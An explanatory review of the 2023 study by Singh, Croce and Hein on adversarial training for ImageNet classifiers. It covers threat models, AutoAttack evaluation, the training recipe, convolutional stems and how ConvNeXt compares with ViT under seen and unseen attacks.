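# Adversarial training for ImageNet: the 2023 study by Singh, Croce and Hein

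## What the study asked and how robustness on ImageNet is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. A neural network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone changes its colours by amounts too small to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify it. At every training step, adversarial training generates new examples of this kind against the current network and trains the network to classify them correctly.

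Singh, Croce and Hein, of the University of Tübingen, presented *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. They applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and asked which network designs and training choices give the most robust classifiers. Until then, researchers had studied adversarial training mainly on ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the 2010s, and on small pictures such as the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, match or beat convolutional networks on ImageNet but hardly work on CIFAR-10, so researchers could not tell from experiments on small images which kind to use.

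The Tübingen group also wanted to know whether a network trained against one kind of change to an image would withstand others. Their best small network was 50.2% accurate under attack, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network of similar size. Their best large network was 56.3% accurate, compared with 53.5%.

### From the attack to the training formula

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples (2014)* describes a simple one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the model's error changes with each colour value in the image, then moves every value a tiny fixed distance in the direction that raises the error. One such step changed the label that GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet network, gave to an ImageNet photograph, although the change to the image was imperceptible.

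Ordinary training offers almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet and an ordinarily trained transformer, which each classified about 77% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. When the attack could change every colour value by up to 4/255 of its range, the accuracy of both fell to 0.0%.

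Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the defence as one optimisation problem nested inside another. For a training set of $n$ images it reads:

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le r} \; L\big(f_w(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\delta$ the change that an attacker adds. The condition under "max" keeps the size of that change, measured in a chosen norm $p$, within a radius $r$. The network $f_w$, with weights $w$, classifies the altered image, and the loss $L$ is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss, summed over all $n$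 images. In practice, each training step runs a short attack on every image in a batch, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary ones.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back inside the radius if it leaves. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this approximation misses by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They ran this check only on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it could not rule out rare points with much higher loss that following gradients would not find.

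### Transformers, convolutional networks and a design in between

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so each early output depends only on a neighbourhood of pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which is not limited in this way. It cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels, turns each square into a vector, and adds information about its position. Attention layers then combine the vectors, so every square can draw on every other from the first layer on. The network has to learn almost all spatial relations from data.

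Some early comparisons found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues objected that these studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT of about 86 million and had trained the two differently. They compared the ResNet-50 with a ViT of 22 million parameters instead. After adversarial training, the transformer still had higher robust accuracy, at 35.5% against 26.4%. They then replaced the ResNet's activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers, with GELU, the smoother one that transformers use, and the ResNet's robust accuracy also rose to 35.5%.

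That result weakens the claim that attention is what makes a network robust, but it comes from a single pair of networks. The two were still trained differently, because the ResNet's adversarial training became unstable or collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and strong image augmentation. ResNet-50 was also no longer the best convolutional network available.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modernised the ResNet in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They started from a ResNet-50 and borrowed design choices from transformers one at a time, such as larger filters and fewer activation functions, but never added attention. Newer training methods alone raised its ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and the design changes raised it to 82.0%. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, processes the image in four stages and halves the width and height of its internal grid between them. Liu and colleagues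 also built Isotropic ConvNeXt, which splits the image into 16×16-pixel squares and keeps the same grid throughout, as a ViT does, but mixes information between squares by convolution.

Singh and colleagues took ConvNeXt and ViT as two extremes and Isotropic ConvNeXt as the step between them. For their main comparison they used small versions of similar size:

| Network | Squares in the standard first layer | Internal grid | Mixing between regions | Parameters |
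|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 4×4 pixels | 56×56, shrinking to 7×7 | convolution | 28.6 million |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 16×16 pixels | 14×14 throughout | convolution | 22.3 million |
| ViT-S | 16×16 pixels | 14×14 throughout | attention | 22.1 million |

The match is imperfect because ConvNeXt-T has nearly 30% more parameters than ViT-S, though all three models need about the same computation per image. Singh, Croce and Hein lacked the computing budget to include other mixed designs, such as the Swin transformer, which applies attention within local windows.

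All three networks normally begin with a patch stem, a first layer that cuts the image into non-overlapping squares and encodes each one separately. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better (2021)* proposed replacing it in ViTs with a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image gradually through several small, overlapping convolutions. Singh and colleagues tested both kinds of stem on all three networks, although the choice had seemed minor in ConvNeXt's development, where switching to a patch stem raised ordinary accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.5%.

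### Three ways to limit an attack

"Small change" needs a definition before anyone can measure robustness. A colour image of 224×224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues measured a change $\delta$ to these numbers in three norms:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_j |\delta_j|$. The radius is 4/255, or about 0.0157.
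- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$. The radius is 2.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_j |\delta_j|$. The radius is 75.

A norm and a radius together define a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Singh and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ attacks and used ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks only for testing, so ℓ∞ attacks are "seen" and the other two are "unseen".

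None of these radii is stricter than all the others, so a network robust at one is not necessarily robust at all of them, as a few concrete changes to an image show.

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ size (limit 0.0157) | ℓ2 size (limit 2) | ℓ1 size (limit 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| every value moves by 4/255 | 0.0157 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| every value moves by about 1.3/255 | 0.005 | 2 | 776 |
| 4 values move all the way from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
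| 75 values move all the way from 0 to 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 75 |

Changing every value in the image by 4/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives three times the allowed ℓ2 size and more than thirty times the allowed ℓ1 size. Changing 75 values from one extreme to the other, the equivalent of 25 pixels, exactly reaches the ℓ1 limit and exceeds the other two. The two middle rows show that the ℓ2 limit also allows some changes that ℓ1 excludes and others that ℓ∞ excludes. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another, so training in one norm does not guarantee robustness in the other two.

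Singh and colleagues tested the two adversarially trained networks of Bai and colleagues, a ResNet-50 and a ViT, against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks their accuracy was nearly equal, at 35.5% for the ResNet-50 and 36.6% for the ViT. Under ℓ2 attacks the ResNet-50 kept 18.2% accuracy and the ViT 41.4%, and under ℓ1 attacks they kept 3.9% and 21.8%. A comparison in ℓ∞ alone would have missed this difference. The gap does not by itself show that attention is responsible, because the two networks were trained very differently.

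### Why the test uses four attacks

True robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. However, an attack may fail because it was weak rather than because the network is robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that weak attacks had often made classifiers look more robust than they were. They retested 49 published classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight.

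Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, an improved PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

One version of APGD is designed to raise the cross-entropy loss, which training normally lowers. It can fail badly when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient then rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, this version left accuracy at 79.7%, while the full set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

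The other APGD version avoids the problem with a different loss, the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The $z$ terms are the network's raw scores: $z_y$ for the correct class, $z_t$ for a chosen wrong class, and $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Increasing this loss raises the wrong class's score relative to the correct one's. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the loss, so inflated confidence no longer makes the gradient too small for the attack to use. The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

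The remaining two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, whereas APGD looks for the most damaging change within the radius. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores and no gradients, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On an ImageNet network with a reported robust accuracy of 33.4%, accuracy was 31.0% under APGD with cross-entropy, 27.7% under targeted APGD, 28.4% under FAB and 46.8% under Square Attack. Under all four combined it was 27.6%, only 0.1 points lower than under targeted APGD alone. Targeted APGD was also the most dependable attack across the 49 classifiers, always within 12 points of the best single attack. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for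 FAB.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. Running it on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take too much computation, so they drew 5,000 at random and fixed the selection for everyone. They also excluded designs that merely obstruct standard attacks, such as classifiers with random components or zero gradients. Singh and colleagues used the same 5,000 images and ran AutoAttack in each of the three norms. For some experiments that needed many evaluations, they ran only targeted APGD, which they estimate comes within 1 to 2 points of the full result.

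Repeating the test with different random seeds hardly changes the score. For example, one ImageNet network's robust accuracy varied by about 0.01 points over four seeds. The choice of images matters more. For a network with robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error on a sample of 5,000 images is about 0.7 points, so a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that a network is better.

Even a strong fixed test gives only an upper estimate of robustness, since a better attack could lower the score. Croce and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.5%. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times, the figure fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack succeeds on noticeably many images that the gradient-based attacks missed, as happened with this classifier. Even with such checks, the score doesn't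 guarantee safety in use, where an attacker need not keep within the limits set by any of the three norms.

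## Training a robust ImageNet classifier, step by step

Singh and colleagues start from a network that classifies ordinary photographs well, then train it adversarially on heavily altered images. For ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem (ConvStem), the full procedure raised robust accuracy from 37.6% to 49.5% without extra training images.

### The procedure

1. Take a network with clean weights, that is, weights from ordinary training on the 1,000-class ImageNet set. Singh and colleagues downloaded most of theirs from timm, a public library of image models.
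2. If the network gets a new stem, give the stem random weights and keep the downloaded weights everywhere else. Then train the whole network in the ordinary way, for 100 epochs if it is small and 50 if it is larger. An epoch is one round through the training set. After this step, the networks came within about one point of the originals' clean accuracy.
3. Train the network adversarially for 50 to 300 epochs. Alter each batch of images at random before attacking it with two steps of APGD.
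4. Test saved versions of the network against a short attack and keep the most robust one. Use separate images for this. Singh and colleagues used 4,000, none of them among the 5,000 in the final test. One attack step was enough to choose between versions of the small networks, but the larger ones needed ten.

The third step used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack | 2 steps of APGD on the cross-entropy loss, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 |
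| Optimiser | AdamW, momentum terms 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.001, reached at epoch 10 (epoch 20 in runs of 250 or 300 epochs), then cosine decay |
| Weight decay | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 |
| RandAugment | 2 operations, magnitude 9, probability 0.5 |
| MixUp and CutMix | both on, MixUp strength 0.8 |
| Random erasing | probability 0.25 |
| Images per batch | 1,392 for small networks, 1,024 for medium, 864 for ViT-B, 756 for ConvNeXt-B |

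The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every update. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The four augmentation methods change images more than cropping does. RandAugment applies random operations such as rotation, MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle.

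Singh and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights, but it had little or no effect on robustness. They give its decay rate as 0.9999 in the main text and 0.999 in the appendix.

### What each step adds

To measure how much each choice contributed, Singh and colleagues began with 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with random cropping as the only augmentation. They then added clean initial weights, heavy augmentation and longer training, one after another. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

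| Network | Random weights, crops only | + clean weights | + heavy augmentation | + 300 epochs instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 | 71.0 / 46.5 | 72.4 / 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 69.1 / 47.5 | 72.7 / 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 / 31.7 | 68.0 / 38.9 | 64.5 / 38.5 | 69.0 / 44.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 62.1 / 33.5 | 69.5 / 41.8 | 69.5 / 42.1 | 70.2 / 45.9 |
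| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 65.2 / 39.2 | 69.2 / 44.0 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 69.9 / 44.0 | 72.5 / 48.1 |

Clean weights helped every network, especially those whose internal grid stays the same size throughout. ViT-S + ConvStem gained 9.9 points of robust accuracy from them, and ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem gained 4.6. Heavy augmentation then added about five points to each version of ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing to the other four networks. On ViT-S + ConvStem, robust accuracy fell from 44.3% to 44.0%, too small a difference to be meaningful, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

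Longer training helped all six networks, again with larger gains for architectures other than ConvNeXt-T. Singh and colleagues conclude that ViTs and isotropic ConvNeXts need more epochs to benefit from heavy augmentation. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't train for 300 epochs with cropping alone. The extra 4.1 points for ViT-S + ConvStem could come entirely from the additional epochs.

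Longer training helped large networks less. Increasing training from 50 to 250 epochs raised ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem from 54.4% to 56.1% and ViT-B + ConvStem from 52.6% to 54.7%.

### Why earlier researchers avoided heavy augmentation

Ordinary training of modern networks depends on heavy augmentation, but several groups had trouble combining it with adversarial training. When Bai and colleagues tried this with a small ViT, training collapsed, and the network kept only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. They concluded that images both augmented and attacked were too hard to learn from. They then increased the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, which raised that accuracy to about 44%. They did not recommend weak augmentation. When they dropped the strong augmentation and switched to the optimiser normally used for convolutional networks, robust accuracy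 under a longer attack fell by 8.4 points.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, recommended light data augmentation. They tried all 16 combinations of RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Robust accuracy was highest, at 39.2%, with none of them or with random erasing alone, compared with 35.4% with all four. For augmentation, their final recipe used only random crops and resizing, horizontal flips and colour changes. They also raised the attack radius gradually over the first ten epochs and set weight decay to 0.5, ten times the usual value.

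On the full ImageNet set, this recipe raised the accuracy of XCiT-S12, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less compute, from 28.7% to 41.8%. Lighter augmentation accounted for 9.4 of those 13.1 points. ConvNeXt-T reached only 0.08% with heavy augmentation, but 44.4% with the light recipe.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found a possible cause. They compared the loss after a short attack of $k$ steps with the loss after a 200-step attack:

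$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}}$$

A value near zero means that the short attack is almost as damaging as the long one. On the XCiT trained with heavy augmentation, short attacks were much less damaging than long ones. Adversarial training relies on short attacks, so that network had been trained against weak ones.

Singh and colleagues argue that heavy augmentation failed in these experiments because the networks all started from random weights. A network with random weights has no useful features, so heavy augmentation and an attack together leave it very little signal to learn from. A network with clean weights already has a low loss on ordinary images. Nearly all the clean networks in the study had also been trained with heavy augmentation, so adversarial training added only the attack. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights, training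 failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues.

Other remedies fit this explanation because they also make the first epochs easier. Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually, and Debenedetti and colleagues did the same with the attack. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a much larger ViT-B from random weights with heavy augmentation over 300 epochs. Singh and colleagues suggest that this worked partly because a longer run allows the learning rate to rise more slowly. They did not measure $d_k$ on their own networks, so it remains unclear whether clean weights also keep short attacks effective.

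Light augmentation improved the robustness of one model and made little difference to another. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem from clean weights for 50 epochs at each of three augmentation levels. Robust accuracy was 42.2% with crops alone, 45.3% with light augmentation (crops, flips and colour changes) and 47.5% with heavy augmentation. Flips and colour changes therefore provided more than half of the gain attributed to heavy augmentation in the main comparison. For ViT-S + ConvStem, the three figures were 44.3%, 43.6% and 44.0%, which gives no reason to prefer any of the levels.

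Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already shown the value of clean weights in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, where ordinary pre-training on ImageNet raised the robust accuracy of ViTs on CIFAR-10 by about 16 points on average. They also recommended MixUp and CutMix and rejected only RandAugment. They saw no benefit from training for 80 epochs instead of 40, whereas every network in the Tübingen study gained from longer training. The size of the training set may explain the difference, since a network can start to memorise CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images much sooner than ImageNet's 1.2 million.

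### Settings that add nothing or do harm

Starting from better clean weights did not produce more robust networks. Singh and colleagues tried weights trained first on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt-T gained 0.2 points of robust accuracy after 50 epochs of adversarial training but lost 0.3 after 300, and ViT-B lost 0.4. Mo and colleagues had also found that ImageNet-21k weights did no better on CIFAR-10 than weights from the 1,000-class set.

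Label smoothing hardly mattered. Values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of one another.

Weight decay is another matter. In their main text, Singh and colleagues write that varying it around the default "does not have any impact on robustness". The figures in their appendix support this only for lower values:

| Network | Weight decay 0.005 | 0.05 (default) | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
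| ViT-S + ConvStem | 44.0% | 44.0% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 47.2% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

Anyone who combines the two published recipes could easily make this mistake, because Debenedetti and colleagues recommend a weight decay of 0.5. In their experiments it added 3.0 points to XCiT-S12. They suspected that strong weight decay helped because they had removed heavy augmentation, which also limits overfitting. If so, a network needs either strong weight decay or heavy augmentation, and using both is too much. Strong decay may also degrade the clean weights that the newer procedure depends on, though nobody has tested this separately.

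### How strong the training attack needs to be

Most earlier ImageNet recipes used one to three attack steps, so a stronger training attack might have explained part of the improvement. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem for 50 epochs with a single step. The network reached 46.4% robust accuracy, compared with 47.5% for two steps. The light recipe also used one step but reached 44.4%, so the extra step explains only a small part of the lead.

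A third step raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem by 0.7 points after 300 epochs, to 50.2%. It raised that of ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem by only 0.1 points, well within the margin of error, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

One attack step can be too few for training a large network, however. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-L12, which has 104 million parameters, against one-step attacks. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.8%, lower than that of the medium-sized XCiT, although it did slightly better than the medium network under a ten-step PGD attack, which is weaker. Training with two-step attacks raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.6%.

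Singh and colleagues compared two-step PGD and two-step APGD for training ConvNeXt-T. APGD gave higher robust accuracy (46.5% against 45.4%) but lower clean accuracy (71.0% against 72.8%). They preferred APGD because robustness was their main goal and APGD needs no new tuning when the radius or number of steps changes.

### What the training costs

Each attack step requires running the network forward and backward once, and so does the weight update that follows. The cost of adversarial training, in passes per training image, is therefore

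$$\text{epochs} \times (\text{attack steps} + 1)$$

By this count, the light recipe for ConvNeXt-T took 110 × 2 = 220 passes and reached 44.4%. Singh and colleagues trained the same network for 50 × 3 = 150 passes and reached 46.5%. (Their text once gives 46.1%, but both of their tables give 46.5%.) With a ConvStem and single-step attacks, they reached 46.4% in 100 passes, and on this basis they describe their training as needing less than half as much computation.

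The count leaves out clean training, which the light recipe does not need. A clean epoch takes one pass per image, and each network with a ConvStem needed 100 clean epochs after the stem was replaced. The network counted at 100 passes therefore took 200 in total, only slightly fewer than the light recipe.

Someone else had trained the downloaded weights, which also took compute. Singh and colleagues don't state how long that training lasted. Bai and colleagues give 300 epochs as the default for DeiT, a standard scheme for training ViTs on ImageNet. The last column of the next table assumes the same length for ConvNeXt-T.

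| Training of ConvNeXt-T | Robust accuracy | Adversarial passes | With clean training of the new stem | With downloaded weights as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light recipe | 44.4% | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Patch stem, 50 epochs, 2 steps | 46.5% | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| ConvStem, 50 epochs, 1 step | 46.4% | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| ConvStem, 50 epochs, 2 steps | 47.5% | 150 | 250 | 550 |
| ConvStem, 300 epochs, 2 steps | 49.5% | 900 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
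| ConvStem, 300 epochs, 3 steps | 50.2% | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,600 |

The procedure takes little compute for someone who can download clean weights, at least with the original stem, but about twice as much as the light recipe for someone who has to train a new design from scratch. The networks that started from clean weights had also received far more training in total, which weakens the comparison with those that started from random weights. A fairer test would give the networks with random weights the passes they saved by skipping clean training, but Singh and colleagues did not run one.

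The experiments took about 20,000 A100 GPU-hours in total, or about 104 days of continuous running on one of the group's eight-GPU machines.

### Reusing the trained networks

Singh and colleagues took networks trained at radius 4/255 and trained them for another 25 epochs at 8/255, with a peak learning rate of 0.0001. At the larger radius, ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem reached 33.2% robust accuracy and ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem reached 29.6%. The best earlier result was 28.7%, from an XCiT-L that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at 8/255 from the beginning.

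Much of that robustness was there before the extra training. A ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem trained for 250 epochs at 4/255 had 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. The fine-tuned model, which started from a version trained for 50 epochs, scored 2.8 points higher, but its clean accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 75.9% for the 250-epoch model.

The group then fine-tuned these 8/255 networks on smaller datasets for 20 epochs and compared them with the XCiT networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255.

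| Network | Flowers-102 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 82.9 / 47.9 | 67.3 / 32.2 | 90.1 / 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 80.4 / 50.9 | 72.3 / 32.3 | 92.7 / 56.0 |
| XCiT-L | – | 70.8 / 35.1 | 91.7 / 57.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 84.0 / 54.8 | 74.8 / 34.2 | 93.6 / 58.2 |

The robustness advantage carried over clearly only to Flowers-102, whose images are about as large as ImageNet's. On the much smaller CIFAR images, the two families were within a point of each other in robust accuracy, though the ConvNeXts had higher clean accuracy throughout. Starting from a robust ImageNet model helps greatly on such small datasets, whichever family the model belongs to. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an XCiT-S12 reached 56.1% on CIFAR-10 with robust ImageNet training and 39.5% without it.

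The same approach works for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), Croce, Singh and Hein built segmentation networks around robust ImageNet classifiers and then trained them adversarially, which cut training time by up to a factor of six. On Pascal-VOC, a standard set of labelled scenes, a network based on ConvNeXt-T classified 71.7% of pixels correctly under attack at 8/255, compared with 0.0% for an earlier defence.

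On ADE20K, a harder dataset, the ConvNeXt-T version classified 55.5% of pixels correctly under attack at 4/255, down from 70.5% without an attack. Pixel accuracy makes the result look better than it is, because large areas such as sky dominate it. Mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions and counts every class equally, fell from 31.7% to 17.2%.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests more broadly whether robust weights are the best starting point. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets, each with roughly 1,000 to 7,000 training images. Four of the five networks with robust weights came from Singh and colleagues, and the fifth was an older ResNet-50. The researchers trained every network with each of two adversarial losses, then ranked the 80 combinations by accuracy on clean images, under ℓ∞, ℓ2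 and ℓ1 attacks, and under common corruptions such as blur.

The top three networks all started with robust weights when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, and again when the researchers trained just the final layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt-B with clean weights from ImageNet-21k came first, and the best network with robust weights, also a ConvNeXt-B, came ninth. Their accuracy averaged 66% and 55%, respectively, over all datasets and tests.

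The longer fine-tuning also gave much better results in absolute terms, since no network averaged above 31% in either of the settings that used less compute. But the top network's lead may come more from its larger pre-training set than from its clean weights. A ConvNeXt-B with clean weights from the 1,000-class ImageNet set, the same images the robust network had trained on, came tenth and also averaged about 55%.

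## Choosing the architecture: the first layers, ConvNeXt or ViT, and unseen attacks

Singh and colleagues tested whether to replace the patch stem with a convolutional one and whether to use a ConvNeXt or a ViT for the rest of the network. Both choices shift ℓ∞ robustness by a few points, and they can shift robustness to the unseen ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks by ten points or more.

### The two convolutional stems

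ConvNeXt's patch stem is a single convolution with 4×4-pixel filters that move four pixels at a time (a stride of 4). Singh and colleagues replaced this layer with two 3×3 convolutions of stride 2. Each convolution is followed by layer normalisation, which brings the values to a common scale, and the GELU activation. The image shrinks to the 56×56 grid in two steps instead of one, and each position in that grid depends on a 7×7-pixel window that overlaps the neighbouring windows.

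ViT and Isotropic ConvNeXt have to shrink the image much further, to 14×14. The group gave them the four-layer stem from *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, again with 3×3 filters and a stride of 2. In ViT-S, the four layers produce 48, 96, 192 and 384 values per position, and each final position covers a window of 31×31 pixels instead of 16×16.

The new stems add little to model size or computation. ConvNeXt-T has 0.1% more parameters and needs 2.9% more operations per image. The increases are 3.3% and 8.1% for ViT-S, and only 0.6% and 2.0% for the larger ViT-B.

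### Gains in small networks

The next table shows how many points of robust accuracy the ConvStem added at each stage of the training procedure, under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks in that order.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, crops only | +0.5 / +11.3 / +9.8 | +1.8 / +19.2 / +19.8 | +2.6 / +3.7 / +5.3 |
| + clean weights | +0.6 / 0.0 / +0.8 | +2.9 / +7.9 / +9.9 | +5.2 / +12.6 / +10.6 |
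| + heavy augmentation | +1.0 / +9.7 / +9.7 | +3.6 / +10.7 / +11.2 | +4.8 / +9.8 / +9.7 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | +0.9 / +10.4 / +9.6 | +1.7 / +12.6 / +13.0 | +4.1 / +12.9 / +11.6 |

For ConvNeXt-T trained from random weights, the stem made almost no difference to ℓ∞ robustness but raised ℓ2 robustness from 28.9% to 40.2% and ℓ1 robustness from 8.8% to 18.6%, gains that testing only ℓ∞ would have missed.

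How much the ConvStem helps depends on the training. When both versions of ConvNeXt-T started from clean weights, each kept 42.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, because clean weights had helped the patch version far more. Adding heavy augmentation lowered the patch version to 38.1% and raised the ConvStem version to 47.8%. Singh and colleagues do not explain why the same augmentation had opposite effects.

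A comparison with an older network suggests that Singh and colleagues' training recipe suits the patch stem badly. Debenedetti and colleagues had trained a standard ConvNeXt-T, with a patch stem, using light augmentation. When Singh and colleagues tested it, it reached 45.3% under ℓ2 attacks and 21.8% under ℓ1 attacks. Their own patch-stem version reached 38.0% and 14.9% after 300 epochs, though it was 4.2 points better under ℓ∞ attacks. The ConvStem version leads the older network by about three points in each unseen norm, compared with about ten over Singh and colleagues' patch-stem version.

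Most ConvStem networks had received up to 100 extra epochs of clean training, which could make the comparison unfair, but this cannot account for the effect in small networks. The networks trained from random weights had no extra clean training and still show large gains. So do the networks from the group's tests of different stem designs, where the researchers went straight to adversarial training after replacing the stem. In those tests, ConvNeXt-T gained 9.7 points in ℓ2 and 12.8 in ℓ1, and ViT-S gained 8.9 and 10.5.

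### Smaller and mixed gains in larger networks

Singh and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across network types and sizes, but their results for larger networks, all adversarially trained for 50 epochs, are more mixed. Each cell gives robust accuracy in percent under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

| Network | Parameters | Patch stem | ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-M | 39 million | 47.2 / 49.0 / 29.2 | 48.8 / 50.6 / 28.1 |
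| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 52.3 / 43.8 / 19.5 | 52.4 / 50.9 / 25.6 |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 50.0 / 52.1 / 33.1 | 52.6 / 54.4 / 31.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 54.3 / 48.5 / 23.7 | 54.4 / 50.1 / 24.8 |

Among the larger networks, only ConvNeXt-S repeats the pattern of the small ones. With a stem of three convolutional layers, ConvNeXt-B gained 1.5 points in ℓ2 robustness and 1.1 in ℓ1, little more than the sampling error on 5,000 images. With the two-layer stem of ConvNeXt-T, it gained only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Both larger ViTs lost ℓ1 robustness with a ConvStem, although the paper's text says that ViT-M with this stem beats its patch version on unseen attacks.

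In these comparisons, the ConvStem improves ConvNeXt's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by at most one point. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, nevertheless repeats the general claim that the ConvStem significantly improves the robustness of both ConvNeXt and ViT.

Something other than model size may weaken the effect. ViT-S, ViT-M and ViT-B started from clean weights trained with three different recipes, and ViT-M's recipe used only light augmentation. An experiment that varied only size would need clean weights from a single recipe.

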